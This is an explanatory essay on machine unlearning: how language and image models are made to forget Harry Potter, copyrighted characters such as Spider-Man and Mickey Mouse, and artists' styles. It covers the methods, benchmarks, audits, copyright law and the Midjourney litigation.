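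The procedure supplies a label for every token in the forget set. In a passage where characters point their wands, the label for "wands" is "gaze". If Harry introduces himself after his name has already appeared, training on the dictionary's replacement would make the model continue with "Jon". To avoid such inconsistencies, Eldan and Russinovich left repeated dictionary terms out of the loss and lowered the scores of replacements already used. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later revised the method to make a model forget one person, partly to prevent the same problem.

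### The first results

To measure what the model retained of the books, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 write 300 prompts based on passages from them. A completion earned a full point if it contained a detail unique to the series and a fifth of a point if it mentioned wizards or similar themes unprompted. They called the average score "Familiarity". A second version of the measure used 30 prompts and added up the probability that the model gave to words specific to the series. They also ran standard tests of general ability, three of which appear here.

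| Measure | Original model | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| ARC-challenge (science questions) | 0.440 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.663 | 0.657 |

A score of 0.007 on 300 prompts is equivalent to about two completions with an unmistakable detail, down from 87. In the new model's completions, Harry Potter was a British actor, writer and director, and his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon.

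Eldan and Russinovich also tried each half of the method alone. Subtraction reduced Familiarity only modestly and had no effect on answers to basic prompts about Harry's friends. The dictionary alone could match the full method's Familiarity score, but it reduced general ability more, with HellaSwag falling to 0.54. Most of the forgetting therefore came from a list of names chosen by GPT-4, and they acknowledge that its own knowledge of the novels probably helped. They doubt that the method would transfer easily to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive terms and more abstract ideas.

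### Text, plot, world or reputation

If a model were trained on everything except the seven novels, its training data would still include encyclopedia articles, film reviews and fan fiction. It would identify Harry Potter as a wizard and could surely name his friends, so it would score well above zero on Familiarity. If the aim was to match that model, a score of 0.007 is too low.

Eldan and Russinovich saw part of this problem. They warn that the method may have the unwanted side effect of removing a "super-set" of the target, including what the model learned from the Wikipedia article on the books. In a Microsoft blog post, they suggest fine-tuning the model afterwards on whatever it should have kept. They report no test of this remedy, and someone would first have to decide what the model should have kept.

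The forget set in "Who's Harry Potter?" included wiki-like entries, so the loss was probably not purely accidental. The paper attributes the few leaks it found to the forget set's lack of material on merchandise and the theme park. For example, when asked for famous fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts, though it placed the school in a "Harry Hex" series by another author. The paper describes the leaks as Wikipedia-level knowledge that nobody would need the books to learn. By that standard, it was acceptable for the model to keep this knowledge, and a larger forget set would have been a mistake.

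"Forget Harry Potter" could mean forgetting the text, the plot, the fictional world or what the public generally knows about the series. Eldan and Russinovich define their target as a subset of the training data, which means the text, but a model scores better on their tests if it forgets all four.

If the concern is copyright, the natural target is the text of the books, and a model may not have memorized much of it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and counted the next 50 as memorized if the model would reproduce them exactly with a probability of at least 0.1%. Most models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a later and larger model than the one Eldan and Russinovich used, had memorized almost all of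 the first Harry Potter novel and could produce a nearly verbatim copy of the whole book from its first few words. Two models could therefore answer questions about Hogwarts equally well but differ greatly in how much of the text a company would need to remove.

Copyright does not protect facts, so some researchers exclude them from what a model should forget. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) requires a model to stop producing near-copies of listed books and news articles but to keep the facts in them and the ability to summarize a chapter. The unlearning methods it tested reduced copying but also removed much of the factual knowledge. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) uses American copyright law to sort questions about books by whether a model should keep the knowledge they test. Reviews, recommendations and basic information are kept.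 Plot and setting are harder to classify, because a summary can be harmless while a new story about the same characters may infringe the owner's exclusive right to derivative works.

### The encyclopedia as retain set

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of unlearning tests, explicitly separates the text of the novels from facts about them. Its forget set is the novels, at 1.1 million tokens, and its retain set is half a million tokens from the Harry Potter FanWiki, a fan-written encyclopedia. For example, a model should forget what Aunt Petunia says to her son about the frying pan but remember which spell opens things. Eldan and Russinovich, by contrast, had put wiki-like entries about the books into their forget set.

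MUSE also has a reference model. Lee and colleagues began with a language model whose training data did not include the novels. They fine-tuned one copy on the novels and the encyclopedia, as the model that must forget, and another on the encyclopedia alone, as the reference. One test gives a model the start of a passage and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the real one. Two others measure how much its answers to questions about the novels and about the encyclopedia overlap with the correct answers. All three scores run from 0 to 100.

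| Model | Copying the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Reference, never saw the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Subtraction only | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

The reference model, which was not trained on the novels, still earns about half the original model's score on questions about them, because some answers are in the encyclopedia and a model can partly guess others. Gradient ascent reduces every score to zero, including the score on the encyclopedia. NPO, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, comes close to the reference model on both measures of the novels. But it loses a third of the original's score on the encyclopedia, so it apparently fails to separate the novels from writing about them.

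The last row is a simplified version of Eldan and Russinovich's method that subtracts the reinforced model's gains as the model generates text and uses no dictionary. It stops most of the copying but removes almost none of the knowledge. That would suit someone who wants the model to forget only the books' text, but it is weak evidence about the full method, because Eldan and Russinovich had already found that subtraction alone hardly works.

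Researchers still use the MUSE task. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes its purpose as removing verbatim content while keeping knowledge of the domain. But some newer forget sets leave out the text that the task was designed to remove, so the algorithm has to generalize from other material on the topic. *DUET* (2026) replaces about 1.44 million tokens of novels with 100 short queries, 1,319 tokens in all. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), a language model wrote a textbook about Harry Potter, which worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels.

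### A different target for each passage

Even if the target is the text of the books, much of that text has little to do with Harry Potter. Georgiev, Park and colleagues, in a post about their research, quote one sentence from the first novel: "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more." A model that had never read the books could predict most of this from other novels or from legal cases. Perfect unlearning would therefore barely change the loss on this sentence, whereas gradient ascent would keep raising it.

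A passage's target loss is the loss a retrained model would have on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model has an average loss per word of 2.9 on the telephone sentence and 0.6 on a sentence full of Quidditch terms, and that a retrained model would have 3.0 and 4.5. If an operator runs gradient ascent until both losses are 3.75, the average is correct, but the loss is now too high on the first sentence and still too low on the second.

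Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the missing targets problem, because the operator does not know the values to aim for. When they ran Scrub on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, different images reached their targets at different times and many then moved past them, so no single stopping point suited them all. Retraining without the forget set can also raise the loss on similar examples in the retain set, so an objective that holds every retained loss in place can be slightly wrong too.

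If the retrained model's outputs were known, the operator could fine-tune the original model to match them, by minimizing

average over x of ‖f(x, θ) − f(x, θ_retrained)‖²,

where f(x, θ) is the model's output on example x. With real outputs from retrained classifiers, Georgiev and colleagues got close to retraining for less than 5% of its computing cost. They then replaced the real outputs with estimates, which came from a formula that predicts how a model's output on x depends on which examples were in its training data. Fitting that formula took thousands of classifiers trained on random subsets of the data. That is feasible for small classifiers but not for a language model, although faster approximations exist and work somewhat less well.

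Generic predictions estimate the same missing targets with little computation. The telephone sentence contains no invented names, so the dictionary would not change it, and most of its labels would be what the model already predicts. The subtraction step pushes the labels away from those predictions, because the reinforced model has just trained on that sentence. The score for "telephone" has probably risen a little there too, and the formula multiplies that gain by five before subtracting it.

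More recent methods try to apply the forgetting loss only to the words that matter. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) separates unwanted words from general ones. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) similarly separates words specific to the target from "structural" ones such as function words and punctuation, and argues that penalizing the structural ones damages the model's general command of language. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) finds the relevant words by comparing two assistant models trained on different data, which is close to the idea of a reinforced model. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, give more weight to words where the model is uncertain, since "the" is usually easy to predict and informative words are not. Uncertainty is a reasonable guide to which words carry information, but not to whether that information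 concerns the target. Many words could follow "several important", so "telephone" might well get a high weight despite having nothing to do with wizards. All these methods address where to apply the loss, and how far to change the model's prediction for each word is a separate question.

### What later audits found

Eldan and Russinovich released their model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge of the books. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) confirmed that its Familiarity score was much lower than the original model's, measuring a 77% drop, and found that the gap persisted in Spanish and Russian. But they suspected that the score overstated how much the model had forgotten, because a completion scores highly only if it contains terms from the series, and the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid those terms.

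One test used 1,239 trivia questions, some of which the model could answer with just "A" or "B". On those, the gap between the unlearned model and the original shrank greatly, and on questions that needed a short written answer, the unlearned model did slightly better. For easy questions, simple classifiers could also extract the right answer from the unlearned model's internal activity as accurately as from the original's. These results look much more like suppression of the knowledge than removal.

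The model had also lost knowledge it was not meant to forget. Lynch and colleagues found lower scores in four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) gives another example, a review of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* that credits the book to an invented author. The model therefore forgot both too little and too much. A dictionary of names could cause both errors, because it discourages words that the books share with other subjects and leaves much of the knowledge behind those words in place.

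How well the method works also depends on the model. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) applied it to several models and then gave them ordinary prompts. Llama-2-7B referred to the series in response to none of the prompts, Llama-2-13B to 15.5% and Llama-3.1-8B to 22.7%.

Knowledge of the books is hard to remove, perhaps partly because each fact can be inferred from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the seven novels as a network of 1,862 entities, such as people and places, with 4,122 relations between them. A search for paths supporting 200 facts to be forgotten found an average of about 20 per fact in one model and 16 in another. A model that loses the direct statement that two characters are brothers can still infer it if it keeps the facts about their parents.

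In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained models from scratch with and without the novels, which Eldan and Russinovich could not do. The models had only a billion weights, and the rest of their training data was ordinary web text. After NPO was used to make a standard model forget the books, fewer than ten steps of further training on excerpts reversed the forgetting, and the model's loss also fell on excerpts that were not used in the retraining. The reference model, trained without the novels, learned the excerpts much more slowly.

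Ghosal and colleagues' own method prepares for deletion before training. They divided the web text into 5,000 clusters by topic, added the novels as another cluster, and gave each cluster its own selection of neurons in addition to those shared by all the text. Material found only in the novels tends to be stored in the novels' neurons. Switching those off produced a model that closely matched the reference model in its loss on the books, its answers to questions and its speed of relearning. But the novels had to be declared a separate source before training, and Ghosal and colleagues leave requests that match no declared source as an open problem. Their model can forget the seven books on demand, but to forget the wizarding world as well, it would also have to lose what it learned from web pages that discuss it, which are in clusters with other material.

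## Mickey Mouse and Spider-Man

Someone can delete the seven Harry Potter novels from a training dataset, but Spider-Man is scattered across film stills, comic panels, toy catalogues, fan art and photos of children in Halloween costumes. A company that wants its image generator to forget him has to decide which of these pictures represent him, and Bogen and colleagues argue that any choice will be too narrow or too broad.

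The choices can be arranged as a series of steps, each adding pictures to the one before.

| Pictures deleted | Where the model can still learn him | What else it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Official artwork and film stills | Costumes, toys, fan art, parodies | Material for criticism and other uses that the law may permit |
| Also costumes and toys, including those in family photographs | Fan art, parodies | Halloween and holiday pictures |
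| Also fan art and parodies | Heroes who resemble him | Drawings that may be perfectly legal |
| Also comic books, spiders and anything red and blue | Almost nowhere | Most superheroes, and a good many animals, flags and uniforms |

Bogen and colleagues concede that the last step would work in a sense, since a model that can't draw anything useful can't draw Spider-Man either. But they doubt it would count as successful unlearning.

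These steps differ greatly in how much they harm the model. Leaving a few thousand Halloween snapshots out of the training data would hardly make a model worse at anything, and only the last step does serious damage. The argument is therefore strongest against a company that promises its model can never draw Spider-Man, and weaker against one that would accept an occasional likeness. The snapshots are hard to find, though. A parent who posts a photograph of a child in costume may caption it with the child's name and the date, and a search for "Spider-Man" would miss it.

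### Mickey Mouse in the holiday photographs

A model trained without a character's official pictures already exists, though its makers built it for another reason. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures could match Stable Diffusion 2. They collected Flickr photographs released under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions, and left out those whose licences forbid adaptations. That gave them about 67 million pictures, 26 million of which can also be used commercially. People who compared pictures from the largest model with pictures from Stable Diffusion 2 showed no statistically significant preference.

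Few of the photographs had useful captions, so Gokaslan and colleagues used BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures, to write new ones. The new captions left out detail. For a picture of Snoopy, BLIP-2 wrote "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and a generator given that caption drew a dog that looked nothing like Snoopy. The missing detail probably helped keep some characters out of the model. Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognisable Elsa from *Frozen* when prompted with her name, but CommonCanvas did not.

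Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas as a stand-in for a model retrained without Disney's pictures of Mickey Mouse. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey, but they do include people's own photographs in which he appears, for example from visits to Disney World. Given only his name, the model still drew a figure that a court might well find too close to the original. When Gokaslan and colleagues tried prompts that hinted at famous characters without naming them, the model produced close likenesses of Elsa, Indiana Jones and Harry Potter, though these were further from the originals than Stable Diffusion 2's.

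The evidence about Mickey is only illustrative. Bogen and colleagues print one training photograph beside one generated picture, and they do not report retraining the model without the photographs to see whether it could still draw him. BLIP-2 and the text encoder, which turns a user's prompt into numbers, had learned from pictures and captions scraped from the wider web. The part of the system that draws could have learned Mickey's appearance only from the licensed photographs, but the other two parts may have helped connect his name to it. CommonCanvas is therefore not a perfectly clean reference, but that probably makes it more typical of real systems, which engineers often assemble from parts that others have trained.

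The licences are a proxy too. A tourist who releases a snapshot under an open licence gives away rights in the photograph, but presumably can't give away Disney's rights in the character it shows. Choosing only openly licensed pictures therefore excluded Disney's own artwork but not tourists' photographs of Mickey. A company could try to delete those photographs, but it would have to find them among 67 million others, and their machine-written captions may describe Mickey only as a cartoon mouse.

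### Substantial similarity and fair use

A company might hope that copyright law marks the boundary of a character if no set of pictures does. American copyright protects the particular way a work expresses something, not the ideas or facts in it. Because the owner also controls adaptations, a new picture can infringe without duplicating an old one. Courts ask whether the new picture is "substantially similar" to the old one in its expression.

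The common tests for substantial similarity are subjective, and Bogen and colleagues stress that no simple formula covers all works and genres. The features that matter vary from case to case, so copying a colour scheme may matter for one work but not another. In *Rentmeester v. Nike*, which they cite, a photographer lost his claim over a picture of Michael Jordan leaping in a pose much like one he had photographed earlier, because the two pictures expressed a shared idea differently. So a rule that catches everything too close to one drawing of Mickey Mouse may not work for another drawing of him, let alone for another Disney character. Researchers can check a model's output against a novel word for word, but they have no comparable check for a character, which can appear in any pose and at any size.

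Even a substantially similar picture may be lawful under fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as parody, criticism and commentary. Courts decide this on the facts of each case, including the effect on the market for the original. Suppose two people ask a model for Mickey Mouse in handcuffs and receive identical pictures. One prints it beside an article criticising Disney's lawyers, and the other sells it on T-shirts. The first person has a much better claim to fair use. Bogen and colleagues add that someone who makes the same picture and keeps it private is unlikely to face any liability.

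A request to forget "infringing pictures of Mickey Mouse" covers both the pictures and what people do with them, but an unlearning algorithm can only change which pictures the model is likely to draw. The algorithm has to treat the critic and the T-shirt seller alike, so however well somebody chooses the forget set, it will either hinder the critic or fail to stop the seller.

Disney's rights also shrink over time, so a forget set that matched them exactly one year would be slightly too wide the next. Mickey's earliest cartoons, from 1928, are now in the American public domain. According to Tom's Guide's *Mickey Mouse is now public domain*, the developer Pierre-Carl Langlais and others responded by training a version of Stable Diffusion on 96 frames from them, and planned to add more as further copyrights expire.

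### Characters that appear without their names

Nobody can compute the legal test, so researchers use a proxy, which is whether people would recognise the character. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose 50 well-known characters from films, cartoons and video games. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can examine images, to decide whether a generated picture showed the intended character, and put its accuracy at 82.5%.

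Playground v2.5, the image generator He and colleagues studied most closely, drew about 60% of the characters when given their names. Descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name still produced about 48%. They also searched the captions in LAION, a large collection of web pictures used to train many generators, for words that often occur alongside each name. Five such words worked almost as well as a full description, and 20 worked better. For some characters two ordinary words were enough, so a user could easily generate the character by accident.

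This likely happens because a generator learns what a phrase means from the pictures it accompanies. If one character dominates those pictures, the phrase becomes something like a second name for that character, whatever it means in ordinary English. The real name can even be less reliable than such a phrase, since slight misspellings usually stopped the generator from drawing the character. An operator who chose a forget set by searching captions for names would miss many of the pictures from which the model learns to link other phrases to the character.

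*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger test by employees of Sony, which has its own characters to protect. In March 2026, they gave 14 image generators 1,809 prompts covering 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. The three strictest services, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name, and nearly all of the named prompts that weren't about logos. When the prompts described the subject without naming it, the 14 generators refused only 7 to 8% on average, and 27 to 28% of the prompts produced something recognisable. The three generators that anyone can download and run refused nothing.

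The refusal figures are more reliable than the recognition figures. Hoag and colleagues took most refusals directly from the error codes that the companies' services returned. They used another AI model to judge whether pictures were recognisable. That model was right on only 67.7% of a separate set of test pictures and tended to flag protected material where there was none. It also counted any famous figure or logo, even if the prompt had not asked for it. The gap between named and unnamed requests therefore looks real, but the true share of recognisable pictures could differ a good deal from 28%.

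### What a filter has to know

A company can leave the generator unchanged and filter its pictures before users see them. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a filter must recognise Spider-Man to block him, and it probably learned to do so from pictures of him. Even if engineers removed every trace of the character from the generator, the system would still contain information about him.

He and colleagues tested a different safeguard, and their results show how specific this knowledge has to be. In one method, which imitates what OpenAI's DALL·E 3 did at the time, GPT-4 rewrites the user's request as a more generic description. In another, the operator adds a negative prompt, which is text that the generator steers away from. The table gives the average number of characters, out of 50, that Playground v2.5 still drew.

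| Negative prompt | User gives the name | GPT-4 rewrites the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Telling the generator to avoid copyrighted characters in general had no effect. Naming the character to avoid helped, and adding the words that lead to the character helped more. Rewriting the prompt was not enough on its own, partly because GPT-4 sometimes included those same words in its description. The best combination did not reduce how well the pictures matched the general traits requested, such as a cartoon mouse. But it works only if the operator already knows which character would appear. He et al. assume that some mechanism identifies the character, sketch two possible ones, and leave less popular characters to future work.

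Recognising famous characters is easier than telling them from harmless look-alikes. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, collected 200 pictures for each of five characters, including Spider-Man. Human judges decided which pictures showed the character and which only resembled it. The seven AI models tested caught nearly all the pictures of the characters but also flagged many look-alikes. Without worked examples, Claude 3.5 flagged every picture of Spider-Man, but only 42% of the pictures it flagged showed him.

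That figure is almost the same as a filter would have scored by flagging all 200 pictures, since about 41% of them showed Spider-Man. The results for the other four characters follow the same pattern. Labelled examples raised Claude's figure for Spider-Man to 56%. When asked to justify some of its false alarms, GPT-4o mini cited a web-slinging pose in one picture and a cape, a mask and dark colours in another. The last row of the first table describes deleting these features. In 2026 Hoag and colleagues tested 14 models as detectors, including much newer ones, and even the best raised many false alarms. All 14 were downloadable, so the strongest commercial models could do better.

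*InGuard* (2026) presents a filter with a more modest target. Its test covers just five listed characters, among them Elsa, Doraemon and SpongeBob SquarePants. The filter should let through look-alikes of these five, as well as copyrighted characters who are not on the list. This makes the task precise, but it no longer follows copyright law. Even the list is not entirely precise, because it includes Snow White. Anyone may draw the heroine of the Grimms' fairy tale, and only later versions of her, such as Disney's, can be under copyright.

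### The studios and Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued it that September. Sizov (2026), in *Midjourney*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, names Bart Simpson and Darth Vader among the characters at issue. Midjourney argues that training on pictures of copyrighted characters is fair use. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said that they want the company to stop copying their films and television programmes and don't want to close it. If that demand were used as a target for unlearning, it would be unclear whether "copying" includes a parody, or a likeness that appears when nobody asked for it.

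A federal court in California has combined the cases, which were still at the evidence stage in October 2026. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), an account of the latest order, mentions no requirement that Midjourney block any character. The court also had yet to rule on Midjourney's attempt to dismiss the claim that it is liable for its users' infringements. Midjourney's argument for dismissal relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about internet providers. The studios reply that the decision does not protect a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

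The arguments over evidence illustrate that fair use depends mostly on facts that are not in the pictures and that an image generator cannot access when it receives a prompt. A judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI, as Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports, and Midjourney then asked for more. It argued that the studios' internal documents could undermine their claims of market harm and might show that they train AI on unlicensed material themselves.

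On September 29, 2026, the judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy every image and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The copy must include the captions, and someone must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios' experts could then look for the full example set, which the estate of Ines Varga could not do. Once they had agreed on what to count, they could estimate how many pictures show Darth Vader and how many of those are official stills, toys or people in costume.

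Such a count would also matter if a company accused of copying retrained its model without the studio's pictures. Bogen and colleagues argue that even if the new model still drew the character, the studio's pictures could have caused the original likeness. Other copies and adaptations may remain in the data, as the holiday photographs did in CommonCanvas, and the new model may have learned the character from them. The researchers are also wary of treating a changed output as proof that the pictures mattered, because two training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different pictures.

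### Reasonable efforts

The law may not require a proxy to match its target exactly, although all these objections assume that it must. Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators could ask companies for reasonable best efforts to remove specific training data and suppress related outputs. They would not expect a company that did both properly to face massive fines when an occasional likeness got through. Official artwork could then be an acceptable forget set, and a list of names and descriptions an acceptable filter, even though each covers only part of the character.

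China's Guangzhou Internet Court took a similar approach in 2024. It held an AI service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and awarded damages. It required the company to filter keywords so that ordinary prompts would no longer produce substantially similar pictures. It did not order the company to delete training data, because the company had not trained the model. The standard concerns outputs under normal use, which can be tested. But a list of forbidden names probably won't meet that standard if a few ordinary words can produce a character as reliably as He and colleagues found.

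American courts may be less forgiving. US copyright law allows statutory damages, the destruction of infringing material and, in some cases, criminal penalties, so a company takes a risk if it relies on having made a reasonable effort. Whether an effort counts as reasonable would also depend on what the court measures. A company that tested its filter only with characters' names could report excellent results while prompts that described the characters still got through. If the court counted only the likenesses that got past the filter, a company could pass by blocking every image of a man in a cape, including parodies and original heroes, and the users it refused would not be parties to the case.

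## An artist's style

An artist's style has no identifying part like Mickey Mouse's ears, and a painter can apply it to olive trees, a chair or a stranger's face. Researchers who want an image generator to forget a style therefore seldom collect a forget set of pictures. Most give the algorithm a short phrase, such as "Van Gogh", and rely on what the model already associates with it, an approach they call concept erasure.

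### How a prompt steers a picture

The generators in this research are diffusion models. During training, engineers add random noise to a captioned picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 or 100 steps. The network's cross-attention layers feed the text encoder's version of the prompt into each prediction.

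To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the program predicts the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + α × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy picture, c is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt, ε is the predicted noise, and α is greater than 1. The part in brackets is the prompt's contribution. If c is "Van Gogh", this includes everything the model associates with him, whether or not it is part of his style.

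### Erasing by name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned this contribution around. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), keeps one copy of the generator unchanged and trains a second copy towards

ε_new(x, c) = ε_old(x, ∅) − η × [ε_old(x, c) − ε_old(x, ∅)],

where η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at one point in a picture the old model predicts noise of 0.20 for an empty prompt and 0.50 for "Van Gogh". The name contributes 0.30. With η at 1, the new model learns to predict 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 when it receives his name. A model that simply ignored the name would predict 0.20, so ESD goes past neutral and steers away from him.

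The operator supplies no pictures. The new copy produces half-finished ones from the phrase, the old copy predicts their noise, and 1,000 training steps complete the job. Gandikota and colleagues derive the formula from the aim that

P_new(x) should be proportional to P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η.

The more strongly the old model associates a picture with the phrase, the less likely that picture becomes. The old model's associations with Van Gogh, including any mistaken ones, therefore fully define the style to be erased.

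The operator also has to choose which weights to train, which affects whether ESD removes the model's response to an artist's name or the style itself. If ESD changes only the cross-attention layers, the style disappears when a prompt contains the artist's name, and other styles change little. If it changes the other layers, traces of Van Gogh also disappear from pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend the first setting for artists and the second for nudity, which a model should avoid even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

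One study erased the styles of four contemporary artists and one manga series, *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen people looked at five real works by an artist and a sixth picture, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth.

| Sixth picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Another real work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Stable Diffusion's imitation | 3.21 |
| A real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
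| Imitation with the artist's name as a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Imitation after ESD | 1.12 |

The viewers rated genuine works only 0.7 points above works by somebody else, and Gandikota and colleagues conclude that style is "highly subjective". ESD's very low rating is hard to interpret. A user who asked for one fantasy illustrator's style and got an image resembling another's might rate it about 3, so a rating near 1 suggests that the model also avoids features the artist shares with similar artists. The study had no retrained model for comparison.

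### What to draw instead

A model made to forget Van Gogh's style must still draw something when a prompt asks for it. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) ask the user to name a substitute, called an anchor concept. It should be similar to the target or broader than it. For Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and the digital artist Greg Rutkowski, they chose paintings in general.

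Their procedure collects 200 prompts close in meaning to the word "painting" and has the model draw 1,000 pictures from them. It then adds "in the style of Van Gogh" or a similar phrase to each prompt and trains the model to minimize

average of w(t) × ‖ε(x, c) − ε(x, c*)‖,

where c is the plain prompt, c* is the prompt with the style added, and w(t) weights the steps of the process. The program holds the first prediction fixed and adjusts the second to match it. An extra term keeps the model able to draw ordinary paintings. If the model predicts 0.30 for "painting" in the earlier example, "Van Gogh" should now also produce 0.30, where ESD would have aimed for −0.10. A request for his olive trees then produces an ordinary painting of olive trees. The whole process takes about five minutes.

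The substitute is part of the request because it determines how much of the old picture survives. "Painting" removes Van Gogh's manner but keeps the medium. With an empty prompt, the result may not even be a painting. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tried "Post-Impressionism", the movement Van Gogh belonged to, which is meant to keep whatever he shared with Cézanne. This substitute did not reliably protect the quality of other pictures. When Kumari and colleagues replaced the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat with either "British shorthair cat" or "Felidae", the family that includes lions, she disappeared both times. This is good evidence that the method removes its target with different substitutes, but a user may still care whether a domestic cat or a lion appears in her place.

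Later researchers have tried to automate the choice of substitute. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) is about finding good substitutes, which are tested on artists' styles as well as objects. Such a search can find a substitute that does little damage to the rest of the model, but it can't determine which one the person asking for the erasure would have accepted.

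Kumari and colleagues also found that erasing Van Gogh by name did not remove all of his work. The prompt "starry night painting" still produced *The Starry Night*. They could remove that painting too by adding its title as a target, but only because someone had noticed it was still there. They also saw some damage to Monet's style.

### Sixty filters and twenty subjects

These early tests covered a handful of artists and relied heavily on pictures the researchers chose to display. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) designed *UnlearnCanvas* as a larger test that a program could score. They started with 20 photographs of each of 20 subjects, such as dogs, towers and sandwiches, and applied 60 style filters from Fotor, an online photo editor, to every photograph. Each of the resulting 24,000 pictures has a style label and a subject label.

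They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these pictures and trained a classifier to recognise both labels. An unlearning method then has to remove one of 50 styles, and the classifier produces three scores:

- forgetting, the share of pictures requested in the erased style that the classifier does not assign to it
- other styles, the share of pictures requested in another style that it recognises correctly
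- objects, the share of pictures whose subject it recognises correctly

| Method | Forgetting | Other styles | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| EDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

ESD and UCE, a method that edits weights directly, look equally good if only forgetting is measured. But UCE also lost two-fifths of the other styles and more than half of the objects. UCE needs a substitute for the style it erases, and Zhang and colleagues used the next style alphabetically in their list of 50, so Monet becomes "Mosaic" and Van Gogh becomes "Vibrant Flow". These substitutes, which nobody would choose for a real request, may explain some of the damage.

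The classifier was 99.9% accurate on pictures from this collection that it had not seen. A similar classifier was 85.4% accurate on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on WikiArt and asked it for pictures by the artists in that collection, the WikiArt classifier matched only 41.2% of them to the right artist. The researchers present the consistency of their own styles as an advantage, and it is an advantage for automatic marking.

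UnlearnCanvas gets this consistency by defining a style as the colour and texture that one Fotor preset adds to a photograph. Its styles include "Van Gogh" alongside "Rust", "Winter" and "Warm Love". The filter leaves the photographed scene in place, so composition and choice of subject can't be part of the style. The style also can't change over time, although Van Gogh painted dark Dutch interiors before he painted yellow fields. A model could even pass the test for forgetting "Van Gogh" by producing images closer to his actual paintings, if the classifier no longer recognised the filter. The benchmark is a sound test of whether a method can remove one consistent look and spare 49 others, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the method can remove a painter's style.

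Zhang and colleagues also tried narrower targets, such as dogs in the Van Gogh style. The model should still draw cats in that style and dogs in other styles.

| Method | Forgetting the pair | Same style, other subjects | Same subject, other styles | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% |

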